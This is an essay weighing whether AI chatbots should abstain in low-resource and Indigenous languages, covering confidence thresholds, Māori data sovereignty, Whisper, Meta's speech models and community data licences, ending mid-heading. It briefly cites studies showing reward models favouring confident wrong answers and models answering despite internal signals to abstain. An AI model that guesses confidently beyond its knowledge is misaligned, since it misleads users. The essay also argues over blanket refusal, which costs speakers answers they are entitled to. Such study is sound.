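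Guessing does more damage in a small language, where the model knows less. If a model knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses the rest, with one guess in ten correct, it gives 36 wrong answers. If it knows only 20 and guesses at the same success rate, it gives 72.

Changing the tests wouldn't be enough, because a similar pressure acts during training. Developers use people's ratings to build a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers as it trains. Human raters often prefer confident answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models inherit this preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Four fairly small reward models scored a right answer that expressed uncertainty above a confident wrong one in only 31% to 57% of cases. An adjustment to remove the bias raised this to between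 roughly 50% and 81%, so developers can reduce the bias. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models often answer unanswerable questions despite internal signals that they should abstain, and developers may be able to use those signals too.

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state a confidence threshold and penalize errors accordingly, as India's engineering entrance exam does. The choice of threshold still matters. Feng and colleagues score a model on whether it was right to answer or abstain, counting a wrong answer and an unnecessary abstention as equally bad. Under this scoring, a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, which is the same as setting c at 1. That threshold may suit a quiz, but it is too low for the learner who has no speaker to ask.

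### Fewer answers for some speakers

The main objection to this view is that it is unfair to speakers of the languages that models know least. They already have the worst service, and if every language has to meet the same standard, they will also get the fewest answers. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) warned that abstention can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups.

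*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares how three commercial systems handle voice assistant requests in different languages. Each system had to identify what the user wanted, and any request on which it was less than 90% confident went to a person. OpenAI's system handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. It had interpreted many of the requests it passed on correctly. For example, it correctly identified a question about the time in all three languages, but its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker got an automatic reply.

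A separate threshold for each language doesn't remove the gap. When Yao and colleagues set the thresholds to allow 5% errors in every language, English coverage was still 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages. Telling a model to be careful may also affect languages unequally. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), a prompt to watch for unsolvable maths problems led multilingual models to reject solvable ones more often in French and Greek than in English.

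Supporters of abstention reply that answering as often in these languages as in others would give their speakers more errors. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, trained a lightweight program to sort news in 16 African languages by topic and refer doubtful articles to a person. With one confidence threshold for all languages, it referred 9.5% of Somali articles and labelled 79.5% of the rest correctly. With a threshold set for Somali, it referred 42.9% and labelled 94.4% of the rest correctly.

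For every 1,000 Somali articles, the stricter threshold loses about 180 right labels and avoids about 150 wrong ones. If abstaining on an article is worth nothing, speakers are better off only when c, the harm of a wrong label relative to the benefit of a right one, is above about 1.2. They lose slightly at c = 1 and gain a lot at c = 3. In languages the program had never seen, abstaining would have lost almost nothing useful. Its labels for the mood of Oromo tweets were right 34% of the time, compared with 33% for choosing at random among three labels.

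This reply seems right about errors, but it doesn't remove the inequality. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) notes that giving every group the same statistical guarantee can make the output less informative for some of them. The two language studies also assume that a person will handle the cases the machine doesn't answer, but a chatbot user who reads "I don't know" usually has nobody there to help.

Yao and colleagues almost closed the gap at the 90% threshold by translating requests into English first. That works when the system only has to understand a request, not when the user wants a sentence in Javanese. Vangala and Navya argue that developers should treat a high rate of abstention as a reason to collect more training data, not to lower the standard. In the meantime, a chatbot could let users choose whether to see its doubtful answers, clearly marked. A fluent speaker who can spot mistakes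 might ask to see them, while a learner keeps the stricter setting.

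## The case for abstaining until the community consents

A confidence threshold wouldn't make a model abstain in a language it already writes well. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all answer questions in te reo Māori, in the standard form that schools teach and national television broadcasts. According to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), companies built this ability by taking, without permission, text and audio that Māori communities and academics had produced. On the consent view, fluency doesn't excuse taking this material, and the model should abstain until the community whose language it is consents.

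### Te Taka Keegan and the fluent chatbot

Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, asked ChatGPT to write in Māori in June 2023 and found the result so good that it scared him. RNZ's *How will ChatGPT impact te reo Māori?* (2023) reports that he guessed OpenAI had scraped social media, and that he expected the language to drift sooner or later towards a ChatGPT version. He said that Māori have lost much of their control over their land and their children's education, and that their data and stories are the last thing they control.

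*Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a paper from Keegan's university, calls machine-generated Māori "ChatGPT reo" and argues that any model working in the language must answer to Māori for its design and application as well as its data. To test something relevant to the drift, the team trained a small classifier to separate machine-translated Māori from authentic text, and it was correct about 98% of the time. This suggests that machine Māori has a recognisable style. But the machine text consisted of translated chatbot exercises, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the subject matter instead. The text also came from Google Translate, not ChatGPT, and the test didn't measure whether speakers pick up the machine's habits. They might, since New Zealand's government wants a million people to speak basic Māori by 2040, and many learners will probably practise with chatbots.

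Keegan does not object to AI that writes Māori. He told RNZ that AI could be a helpful tool if Māori trained it, iwi (tribes) controlled it, and it sent nothing back to the "mothership". In Te Ao Māori News' *Whose history the pressing question for AI Maori data scientist* (2023), he raised language sovereignty as an issue specifically when people ask a question in Māori and expect a reply in Māori, but he thought historical accuracy was more critical at the time. More recently, he told the Waikato Herald that Māori language and knowledge are "too important to hand over" to overseas technology.

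### Te Hiku Media and Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper, a program that turns speech into text, in September 2022. The company had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 of Hawaiian. The Māori audio is only a fifth of one per cent of the total, but a person listening eight hours a day would need nearly six months to hear it all.

Staff of Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, responded in a post titled *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). The programmer Simon Willison (2023) picked out its main questions, which were where OpenAI got Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from that data and release the result openly. OpenAI didn't name the source in its Whisper paper, so the Te Hiku team inferred that the company had scraped the data. OpenAI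 didn't respond when a reporter asked about this for Context's article *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*.

The post gave examples of Whisper getting Māori wrong, but errors were not the main complaint. Te Hiku fine-tuned Whisper on recordings it looks after and got much better transcripts, including punctuation. It still wouldn't use the model in production, according to a summary in Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*. A later version of Whisper transcribed Māori so well that the Waikato team saw no need to fine-tune it. Better transcripts would have resolved Te Hiku's objection if it had been only about errors.

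The team was concerned about who decides and who benefits. The extracts in *Cultural Case Study* include a warning that authoritarian governments could adapt Whisper to spy on Indigenous groups, and the view that only Māori should sell the Māori language as a service. Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, had already argued that free release favours whoever is best placed to exploit it. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona (2022) compared adding people's recordings to open collections with carrying their artefacts off to museums. Mahelona was still criticising large companies' language projects in September 2026, on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000.

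Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Context that it was up to Māori to decide "whether Siri should speak Māori". This goes further than the questions about Whisper's data, because Jones was claiming a say over Siri's output.

### Meta's speech models

In a June 2026 statement, Pine, the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project describe a "smash-and-grab" approach to language data. Their main example is Meta, which they say built text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages of Canada from scraped recordings and released them without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used. They don't name the languages. Mahelona contributed to the statement, so it isn't wholly independent of Te Hiku's criticism.

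The systems belong to a project that Meta announced in May 2023. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team made them. The team collected 1,626 recordings of people reading the New Testament in 1,362 languages, about 55,000 hours in all. The recordings came from bible.com, goto.bible and the website of Faith Comes By Hearing, a Christian nonprofit in New Mexico. Software matched the sound to the written text and cut each chapter into verses averaging 12 seconds. After discarding poor matches, the team had 1,107 languages left and trained a separate speech synthesiser for each.

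Almost every recording had a single reader, and where a language had several recordings, the team chose one to avoid mixing voices. So in most of these languages the synthetic voice is probably modelled on one person, who presumably agreed to read scripture without knowing that anyone with a computer would be able to make that voice say something else.

According to the June 2026 statement, Meta's staff reported consulting no Indigenous communities or speakers, and the statement cites "Section 2.3". The paper has no Section 2.3, because its second section is a review of earlier research without numbered parts. The number may belong to another article that the statement links to at the same point. Pratap and colleagues do report some consultation. They asked native speakers of a few languages, including Mongolian and Persian, whether the transcripts leaned towards religious words, and they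 say they couldn't find speakers for most of the languages they studied. They also consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians wouldn't consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. Their discussion of ethics treats the recordings as religious material and doesn't mention asking a language community for permission, which is consistent with the accusation but isn't an admission.

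The statement also alleges an apparent breach of the publisher's terms. Faith Comes By Hearing's *License* (2021), which covers developers who connect their apps to its Bible platform, limits users to personal, non-commercial listening through the platform and requires further consent for anything else. Developers may use the content only in ways that bring "glory to God". Training and releasing a speech synthesiser seems well outside these terms. A breach looks likely but isn't established, because the licence binds those who connect to the platform, and Meta may have obtained the files another way. The licence also lets the publisher sign separate sharing agreements, though Pratap and colleagues mention none when they list their sources.

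Meta presents its speech work as a way to improve access and preserve languages. *Preserving the World's Language Diversity Through AI* (2023) explains that the largest existing speech datasets covered at most 100 languages, so the company turned to religious texts, which have publicly available recordings in many more. Pratap and colleagues hope their work will contribute in a small way to preserving linguistic diversity, and for a language with no speech technology, that benefit could be real. But public availability shows only that Meta could download the recordings, not that the communities consented to this use.

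Permission from the publisher wouldn't have been enough either. The licence protects Faith Comes By Hearing and the copyright holders of the translations. API.Bible, a similar platform, says in *What If I Want to Train AI With a Copyright Bible?* that it requires written permission from both API.Bible and the rights holder, who may not speak the language. This is why the June 2026 statement asks companies how they secure consent from both copyright holders and Indigenous communities.

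### What the frameworks ask for at each stage

A company collects data, trains a model, releases it, and runs it for users. Most of the demands concern the data and the model's release.

| Stage | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Collection | CARE calls for free, prior and informed consent. Pine wants consent from communities as well as copyright holders, and advises communities to guard their websites against scraping. |
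| Training | Pine asks how companies secure consent before they create a model. Mahelona and colleagues ask who gave OpenAI the right to build on the data. |
| Release | Pine opposes open release without clear consent from a community language authority, and asks what stops companies from releasing models that perform badly. |
| Use | Pine wants communities to decide how others use and distribute synthesised audio. Te Hiku wants Māori to decide whether Siri speaks Māori. |

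Where the frameworks mention use, it is mostly the use of data. The Māori data sovereignty principles of 2018, which *Cultural Case Study* quotes, give Māori a right to control Māori data from its creation to its "use and reuse". A researcher who runs a new analysis on old health records is clearly reusing data, but it's much less clear that a chatbot is doing so when it writes "good morning" in Māori. The principles also predate ChatGPT by four years.

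The eighth of Pine's ten questions for technology companies comes closest to a rule for chatbots. It covers models that perform badly and how companies respond when communities object to a tool. A company could answer the first part by testing its model and holding it back, but it would still have no guidance on what a released model should do when a learner asks for a greeting.

The statement is firmer about speech, requiring consent throughout a project and before anyone deploys a model or distributes synthesised speech. But that advice is for companies that want to support language revitalisation, and it assumes a project with community partners. A general chatbot that learned some Cree from a web crawl has no such partners, and perhaps nobody at the company knows it can write Cree.

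### From data rights to silence

None of the documents spells out the argument needed to get from these demands to a duty to abstain. That argument would go roughly as follows.

1. A community has the right to decide how others use texts and recordings in its language.
2. A company trained a model on them without the community's permission.
3. Every reply in the language is a further use of those texts and recordings.
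4. A company should stop any use for which it lacks permission.

It follows that the model should not reply in the language until the community agrees.

Step 2 is harder to establish than it looks, because some text is already licensed for reuse. The Waikato team trained its own experimental models partly on Māori Wikipedia articles, government documents from a web crawl and theses from open university archives. Wikipedia's contributors have already licensed their work for reuse. If a company used only text licensed in this way, the copyright holders would have agreed, and the remaining dispute would be whether the community must agree too, as someone who accepts step 1 will say it must.

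Step 3 is weaker. Someone who learned Māori from a stolen textbook doesn't steal it again each time she greets a neighbour. A company, unlike her, sells the ability to millions of people, but this shows that it profits from the taking, not that every sentence reuses a particular text. The step becomes more convincing as the output gets closer to an identifiable source. A synthetic voice modelled on one reader clearly uses that reader's recording, and a story recited almost word for word uses the story. But "good morning" appears in thousands of texts, and the model would write it just as well without any one of them.

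If step 3 holds, it rules out more than replies in the language. A model that reads a question in Māori and answers in English relies on the same Māori texts, as does Whisper when it translates Māori speech into English. A company that accepted the argument would also have to stop its model from understanding Māori, and someone who asked a question in Māori would not even get a reply in English.

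As for step 4, instead of abstaining, a company could pay for past use, share control of the model, retrain it without the disputed data, or accept a community licence. Some of the harm from abstaining falls on speakers, who did nothing wrong.

The best argument for abstaining across a whole language seems to be a shorter one, which starts from the demand for consent before deployment. A general chatbot is one product that works in hundreds of languages. If its maker needs a community's consent to deploy a model of the language and doesn't have it, the maker can either withdraw the whole product or switch off that language. Makers are unlikely to withdraw the product, so in practice the demand for consent becomes a demand to abstain. This argument doesn't need step 3, but it extends a rule about partnerships to products that have no partners. That seems a fair reading of the rule, since the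 first of Pine's ten questions is how companies obtain consent before they create large language models.

Keegan's worry about drift would justify abstaining more directly, because a model that writes no Māori can't change how people write it. The worry would apply even to a model trained entirely on licensed text, but for now it rests on a prediction.

### Restricted knowledge and the voices of the dead

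Some knowledge is off limits no matter how a model acquired it. Under the 2018 principles, Māori decide which data is tapu (access is controlled) and which is noa (open). Sonny Ngatai, who promotes te reo Māori, told RNZ that he wanted to see the language everywhere, from the backs of chocolate bars to ChatGPT, but he made an exception for stories, narratives and tikanga. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI ethicist, told Context that communities need control of their data to protect sacred or deeply sensitive knowledge.

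This is a stronger ground for abstaining because the disclosure itself is the harm. Abstaining prevents that harm each time, and nobody has to show that the model's reply reuses a particular text. The objection also holds when the source is lawful. An anthropologist may have published a description of a ceremony a century ago, and the copyright may have expired, but the people who perform it can still object to a chatbot reciting it. Other users lose little, since a learner can still get her greeting.

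A restriction on sharing a story applies in every language, because telling the story in English discloses as much as telling it in Māori. A chatbot that refused to write any Māori but told the story in English would disclose the protected knowledge while withholding harmless uses of the language. Developers would therefore have to restrict topics rather than languages.

Restricted material is difficult to identify, because nothing in a web crawl marks it as restricted. Someone with authority would have to tell the developer what to withhold, and a detailed list of secret songs would itself give secrets away. A broad category such as healing ceremonies avoids this problem but also covers material that the community is happy to share. Some knowledge is open to certain members of a community and closed to others, and a chatbot can't verify who is asking. For such topics, the best response is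 probably to refer the user to the community, which can decide case by case.

Pine reports that communities also fear AI tools will impersonate their members, especially those who have died. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, writes that learned elders used to shy away from recordings of themselves and their voices. If a reader whose recordings trained one of Meta's models has died, anyone who has the model can still make that voice say whatever they type. The case for consent here doesn't depend on any theory of who governs a language, because the reader could have been asked.

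### Training that has already happened

Supporters of answering object that a refusal gives nothing back to the people whose texts a company copied. Those who favour consent can reply that having already done something wrong doesn't justify continuing it, just as someone who moved into a house without permission can't undo the past year but can still move out. That is true, but the comparison is limited because moving out gives the owner the house back, while an AI system's refusal to answer doesn't give the community back what was taken.

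Abstaining gives a community leverage only while the company wants to offer the language again. A company might want to restore te reo Māori because it has official status and government support. But the company would lose almost no income by dropping a language with ten thousand speakers, and might find that easier than negotiating. Unless the company also has a duty to approach the community, the abstention may be permanent.

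A company cannot make a model abstain after releasing it openly. Copies of Whisper and Meta's speech models are on computers that neither OpenAI nor Meta controls, so a later refusal by either company would not affect them. This is a good reason for the June 2026 statement to put so much weight on consent before release.

Other remedies do give people back control of their data. Hill reports that Amber Craig, the Māori technologist, uses case studies of families in the Wairarapa region who have regained it. People at Papawai Marae, a Māori community centre there, are working out how to recover data about their land and water and host it on that land.

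### Whether anyone owns a language

One might argue that a community can withhold its recordings but not its language. A recording has a maker, a date and usually a copyright owner, while a language has none of these. Its speakers learned it from one another, outsiders may learn it too, and nobody needs a licence to say "kia ora".

Defenders of consent can appeal to stewardship, as Craig does, rather than ownership. Mahelona points to a 1986 report by the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown. The tribunal agreed that te reo Māori is a taonga, a treasure, although its recommendations generally aren't binding. People who care for a language can have a strong claim to be consulted about it even if they can't forbid anyone to speak it. But the consent view needs a stronger right, the right to refuse.

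Māori can also use this objection against companies. Context reports that Air New Zealand angered Indigenous leaders in 2019 when it tried to trademark a logo containing the words "kia ora". If nobody owns a greeting, the airline doesn't either. This argument is weaker against a chatbot that writes "kia ora", because the chatbot leaves everyone else free to use the phrase.

Te Hiku's position that only Māori should sell the language as a service rests more on history than on ownership. The team argues that non-Māori once tried to make the language extinct, so others shouldn't now profit from its revival. This is a serious argument, but it is about money, and it supports a share of the income or a licence at least as well as it supports abstaining. Taiuru objects that Māori themselves are "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercialising their language. He mentions an online dictionary that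 charges its users, and translators who created Māori terms for phones and printers but don't share them. A Te Hiku supporter could reply that Māori charging for their own language differs from an American company charging for it. It does, but in either case a learner who can't afford the dictionary can't use it.

Ngapera Riley, whose company Figure.NZ works to open up New Zealand's data, shares the worry about misuse but told RNZ that the company had decided it was better to let people use information than to hide it. The community asked to consent to a Māori chatbot would include Riley and Ngatai as well as Te Hiku, and all three might answer differently.

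## The case for models licensed by the language community

Some communities and researchers favour licensed models, for which the people who look after a language's recordings and texts license them on terms that those people set. A general chatbot could then send someone who writes in Māori to such a model. Currently, that person gets an answer from a chatbot whose maker never asked Māori for their data, and if companies had to get consent first, as some want, the person might get no answer.

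So far the licensed material is mostly speech. Two African collections released on such terms contain 10 and 51 hours of people reading aloud, which is enough to adapt an existing speech recogniser but far too little to train a chatbot. The proposal is therefore most realistic for narrow tools, such as transcription and pronunciation practice. A learner who wants a conversation would still need a general model.

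### Three licences

*Kaitiaki* means something like guardian or custodian, and under Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licence, Māori data is something to look after. The broadcaster has written a separate version for each of its tools. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the service that lets outside programmers use its Māori speech software. Te Hiku keeps guardianship of the service, and whoever submits a recording keeps guardianship of the recording. Applicants may use the tools if their intentions fit tikanga, Māori custom. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, reports that they must also sign a binding agreement, and lists the forbidden uses as surveillance, tracking, building Māori text or speech collections, mining Māori data, and anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty.

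Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers a tool that runs on the same service, describes using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models as a "direct violation". Recordings made in the pronunciation app Rongo stay on the learner's device unless she chooses to share them. If she does, Te Hiku Media becomes their guardian and may use them to improve its own models. None of these texts sets a price. They all describe the licence as a work in progress, so a business that relies on it can't be sure of next year's terms.

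The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, came out in September 2024. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, explain that they designed it because ordinary open licences give a Kenyan university and a multinational the same rights, although only the multinational has the computers and money to profit quickly. CIPIT, the Kenyan law centre that helped draft NOODL, summarises its two tiers clause by clause in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*. Citizens and residents of developing countries may use, change and share the data free of charge, but they must credit the contributors and put the same licence on anything they adapt. Users elsewhere must pay royalties or provide some other benefit before they start. Anyone who breaks the terms loses the rights automatically but gets them back by fixing the problem within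 30 days.

Accounts of NOODL differ on whether it limits commercial use. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell products only outside the developing world. On that reading, a Kenyan start-up could sell an app for Dholuo, a language of western Kenya, in Germany but not in Kisumu, an odd result for a licence meant to help local business. But in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing* (2026), Tarkowski found no general limit on commercial use in the legal text. Mozilla commissioned that review after supporting the licence's development. A start-up would need a lawyer to settle the question before it built anything.

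NOODL defines a developing country as any country the World Bank doesn't class as high-income. As Tarkowski points out, that put Chinese AI companies in the free tier. Some people at Lelapa AI, a South African research company, had wanted that tier limited to Africa, and Lelapa later wrote its own licence, Esethu.

In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) apply this licence to ten hours of isiXhosa speech from eight readers. Anyone may use the recordings for research under a standard Creative Commons licence that requires credit, bars commercial use and requires adaptations to carry the same terms. Commercial users need a separate agreement and pay a fee, which Lelapa waives for African companies. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. The test for companies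 based in Africa doesn't mention ownership, so an American firm's subsidiary headquartered in Nairobi might pay nothing.

All income must go into producing more isiXhosa data or, if the parties agree, data in other African languages. The framework's stated aim is to leave ownership with speakers, but the published contract clauses bind two parties, apparently Lelapa and its data partner, Way With Words. The eight readers received a fair rate, but those clauses don't give them or other isiXhosa speakers a vote.

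| | Kaitiakitanga | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the rights** | Te Hiku Media, as guardian; people who submit recordings to its tools remain their guardians | Whoever provides the dataset | The dataset's curators, as stewards |
| **Who may use it free** | Nobody automatically; applicants for the speech service need approval | Citizens and residents of developing countries | Anyone, for research; African companies, for business, once they have an agreement |
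| **What it forbids** | Surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building Māori datasets | Adding restrictions, or adapting the data without passing on the same terms | Commercial use without an agreement |
| **What commercial users owe** | No published price | Royalties or another benefit before use, if they are from a rich country | A fee, waived for African companies |
| **What happens on breach** | No published penalty, but users have signed a contract | Rights end, and return if the user complies within 30 days | The same for the research licence; no penalty in the published commercial clauses |

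### A company and a university ask for the same recordings

Suppose a community has 50 hours of recorded speech. An American company wants to fine-tune a speech recogniser on it and sell transcription. A university in the community's country wants to fine-tune the same recogniser for research and publish the result.

Under Te Hiku's terms, both applicants have to ask permission. The public versions of the licence offer access to finished tools, not the recordings behind them, so neither could fine-tune a model without a special arrangement. The university probably has the better chance, particularly if Māori led the project, since the Te Hiku Media terms for Rongo allow for Māori-led research on pronunciation. The company might get permission to use the transcription service, but not to train its own recogniser on the transcripts.

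If the recordings were under NOODL, the university could start the same day and pay nothing. The company would first have to deliver whatever benefit the community had set, which could be money, computing time or a share of the work. Omino told a session of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, that most communities she had spoken to wanted something lasting that everybody could use, and that a royalty didn't quite provide that (IGF's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025)).

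Under Esethu, the university could also start at once. The company's researchers could too, if their project really was non-commercial, but the company would have to negotiate and pay to sell transcription. If the university later set up a business, that business would also need an agreement but would not have to pay a fee.

The terms become harder to apply once the university publishes its model, because a fine-tuned recogniser contains numbers adjusted in training rather than the recordings themselves. NOODL and Esethu put conditions on "adapted" material, and copyright lawyers haven't settled whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data. If it does, the university must pass on its model under the same licence, and NOODL users in developing countries are supposed to keep what they share within the developing world. If it doesn't, the university can put the model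 online, and the American company can download it without paying for the 50 hours. Rajab and colleagues released their own fine-tuned isiXhosa models for public use, but the commercial clauses they published cover only income from the dataset. A licence can close this gap, at least on paper, by expressly protecting models derived from the data, as Te Hiku's licence for its speech service does.

When the recogniser transcribes a customer's phone call, the transcript contains nothing from the original 50 hours of recordings, so the NOODL and Esethu licences almost certainly don't apply to it. Te Hiku deals with this by contract, letting the customer keep guardianship of the call but forbidding anyone from using the service to build a Māori dataset.

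The only dataset to use NOODL so far shows that the terms can be uncertain even before anyone trains a model. *DhoNam* (2025), from the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, contains 51 hours of Dholuo from 59 speakers. Contributors chose the licence in workshops where lawyers explained the alternatives. The download page forbids voice cloning, which protects the speakers against a harm that a rule about sharing data might miss. However, it also forbids re-sharing the dataset, which NOODL allows, and it says that users from developed countries "are encouraged" to form partnerships that benefit the community. NOODL requires these users to provide a benefit before use, but a company that read only the download page could reasonably conclude that it owed nothing.

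### Income and enforcement so far

Tarkowski's April 2026 review describes no payments under NOODL and no case of anyone enforcing it. The license's benefit-sharing rules still lacked worked examples, and Tarkowski asks what communities could do if a company ignored the rules. Kukutai describes Te Hiku's signed agreements but no disputes over them.

For Esethu there is a forecast but no receipts. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could take the isiXhosa collection from 10 hours to 893 in a year and pay for four full-time transcribers. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of what the first ten hours cost to make and grows by 20% a quarter. On those figures, a year's income comes to

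3 × 1% × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728) ≈ 16%

of the original cost, enough for less than two more hours of speech. The forecast must rest on something else as well, perhaps a rapidly growing number of customers. Without that, fees from one small dataset would not sustain anything, and a community would still need grants.

The lack of income matters less for NOODL, because a benefit under that licence needn't be money. Partnerships with universities or free access to a finished tool would also count as success. But the licence has been in use on a dataset only since late 2025, so it is too early to say whether companies will offer either.

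### Open to everyone, or on different terms

Okorie and Omino make their case through a story based on conversations with African researchers. Four friends build a data collection covering 20 African languages, and their funder releases it under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up all rights. A global company uses the collection to make a translation product that the schools and start-ups whose people contributed cannot afford. Everyone had the same legal right to the data, but the company could use it sooner and at a larger scale.

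The story shows how open release could go wrong, but not how often it does. The friends also still have their data, which any local competitor can use to build a cheaper product. The competitor lacks computers and staff, and a licence helps with those only if the company agrees to pay enough. The company may also pass the fee on to the schools, or decide that the language isn't worth supporting.

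Defenders of open licensing want to avoid these negotiations. Under an open licence, researchers don't have to wait for permission, and people unknown to the licensor can find uses for the data. Open licensing can also leave ownership with those who collected the data. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* presents a collection of speech in African languages, including Dholuo. The project's African partners keep ownership of what they collected but release it under an open licence. For Okorie and Omino, what matters is a say over who profits, which this kind of ownership doesn't provide.

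Restrictions can also keep out people who would help. NOODL sets terms by where users live rather than how they plan to use the data. A Dholuo speaker doing a doctorate in London would apparently owe the community a benefit before studying her own language, while a large company in Shanghai might owe nothing. Te Hiku avoids such results by having a person review each request, but that takes time. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023) says that the team is too small to answer everyone and that it prioritizes Indigenous communities. Esethu handles this problem best because research use is free everywhere.

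Licences can also stop researchers from combining datasets. Collections in minority languages are often too small to be much use alone, so researchers want to merge them. Van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, notes that nobody can publish a dataset that combines material under two common Creative Commons licences, one that bars commercial use and one that requires adaptations to keep the original terms. The isiXhosa recordings are under a non-commercial licence. NOODL adds another set of terms to reconcile, and its designers accept that more licences will mean more confusion. They want tools that check compatibility, and fewer funders who dictate the licence.

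The best reply to the worry about lost research is that without a restricted licence, the data may not be released at all. Rajab and colleagues mention an earlier project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. The team didn't release them because it couldn't find an African-centred licence that would benefit the people who had made them. Even a strict licence would have given researchers more access than they got. Omino, quoted by Tarkowski, says communities do want to share, but "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them".

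Creative Commons, a leading promoter of open licences, has moved some way towards this position. *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* (Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, 2026), which it published with the Indigenous-rights organisation Local Contexts, accepts that there can be legitimate reasons not to share heritage openly. So the remaining disagreement is about which material needs protection. Voice recordings, sacred stories and a list of farming words needn't all have the same licence, and Okorie and Omino themselves suggest that different sectors may need different licence terms.

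### Companies that never sign

A community can't enforce a licence against a company that violates it undetected. Okorie and Omino concede that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace infringers, let alone sue them. Fifty hours of speech would be a tiny part of a large company's training data, and the model wouldn't come with a list of sources.

The company may also have a legal right to use the data without permission. Licences such as Esethu's research tier depend on copyright, and Creative Commons terms don't apply where a copyright exception already permits the use. If a court rules that such an exception covers AI training, the ban on commercial use wouldn't stop a company that had obtained the recordings lawfully. Te Hiku's method has the advantage that a signed contract gives the owner a separate claim, but only against the person who signed it, not against anyone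 she passes the files to.

Many communities also don't own the recordings they would like to license. Copyright usually went to the researcher or official who made the recording, as Anderson and colleagues explain. Jesse Walter Fewkes, an amateur anthropologist, recorded Passamaquoddy people in Maine in 1890, and the wax cylinders went to the Library of Congress under Fewkes's name. The Passamaquoddy have since attached labels to the recordings saying how others should treat them. Such labels help people who want to act responsibly, but Kukutai notes that they aren't legally enforceable and that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law.

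A company may not need the licensed data. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of Dholuo under CC0, and volunteers had checked 30 of them. Anyone unwilling to negotiate over the 51 licensed hours can use the Mozilla recordings instead. A community can bargain effectively only over material that is better than what is free, or that nobody else has.

Supporters of licensing have some good answers to this. The strongest protection is keeping the data on the community's own servers. Te Hiku doesn't have to trace misuse of recordings that never leave its servers, and it can presumably cut off a customer who breaks the rules. First Nations in Canada added this kind of physical control, which they call possession, to their data standard. The drawback is that outsiders can't inspect or improve the data. A large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect may also prefer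 a clear agreement to a public dispute, and without a licence even a well-meaning company doesn't know whom to ask or what to offer. For companies that these measures don't restrain, Omino told the IGF session that there should be regular public audits and penalties for breaking community agreements. Okorie and Omino want governments to set a standard for all AI developers, which amounts to conceding that licences aren't enough on their own.

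### The model underneath

Even a company that follows every term of a licence may be adding the licensed data to a model built from unlicensed data. To show that their ten hours of recordings were useful, Rajab and colleagues used them to fine-tune a speech recogniser that the Meta project had trained partly on New Testament recordings. The share of isiXhosa words it got wrong fell from 36% to 31%. The isiXhosa readers had agreed to the use of their voices, but the New Testament readers probably had not.

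The isiXhosa speakers can't consent on behalf of the people in the recordings Meta used. Anyone who objects to Meta's use of those recordings should object to the fine-tuned model too. Te Hiku applied the same principle when it declined to put its fine-tuned version of Whisper into production. But a community with ten hours of speech would find this principle hard to follow, because it would have to train a recogniser from almost nothing. A chatbot needs vastly more data, so the community would have to wait indefinitely for one.

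A community might reasonably decide to use the tainted model anyway. Refusing it would not remove anyone's voice from it, and would leave isiXhosa speakers with a worse tool while Meta kept the original. The community would get a real but limited benefit, since it would decide what happens to its own recordings and might earn something from them. It could also require anyone who fine-tunes a model on its data to publish the name of the base model, so that users and other communities know what the tool was built on.

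## How often models err in these languages and invent cultural detail

How much harm a model would prevent by abstaining depends on how often its answers would be wrong. Most studies find that models err more in languages with less data, but the study covering the most languages found no such pattern. The findings differ largely because the researchers measured different things. Hardly any of them tested an endangered language, so their results are only indirect evidence about the learner who wants a greeting in her grandmother's language.

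### Thirty languages and four

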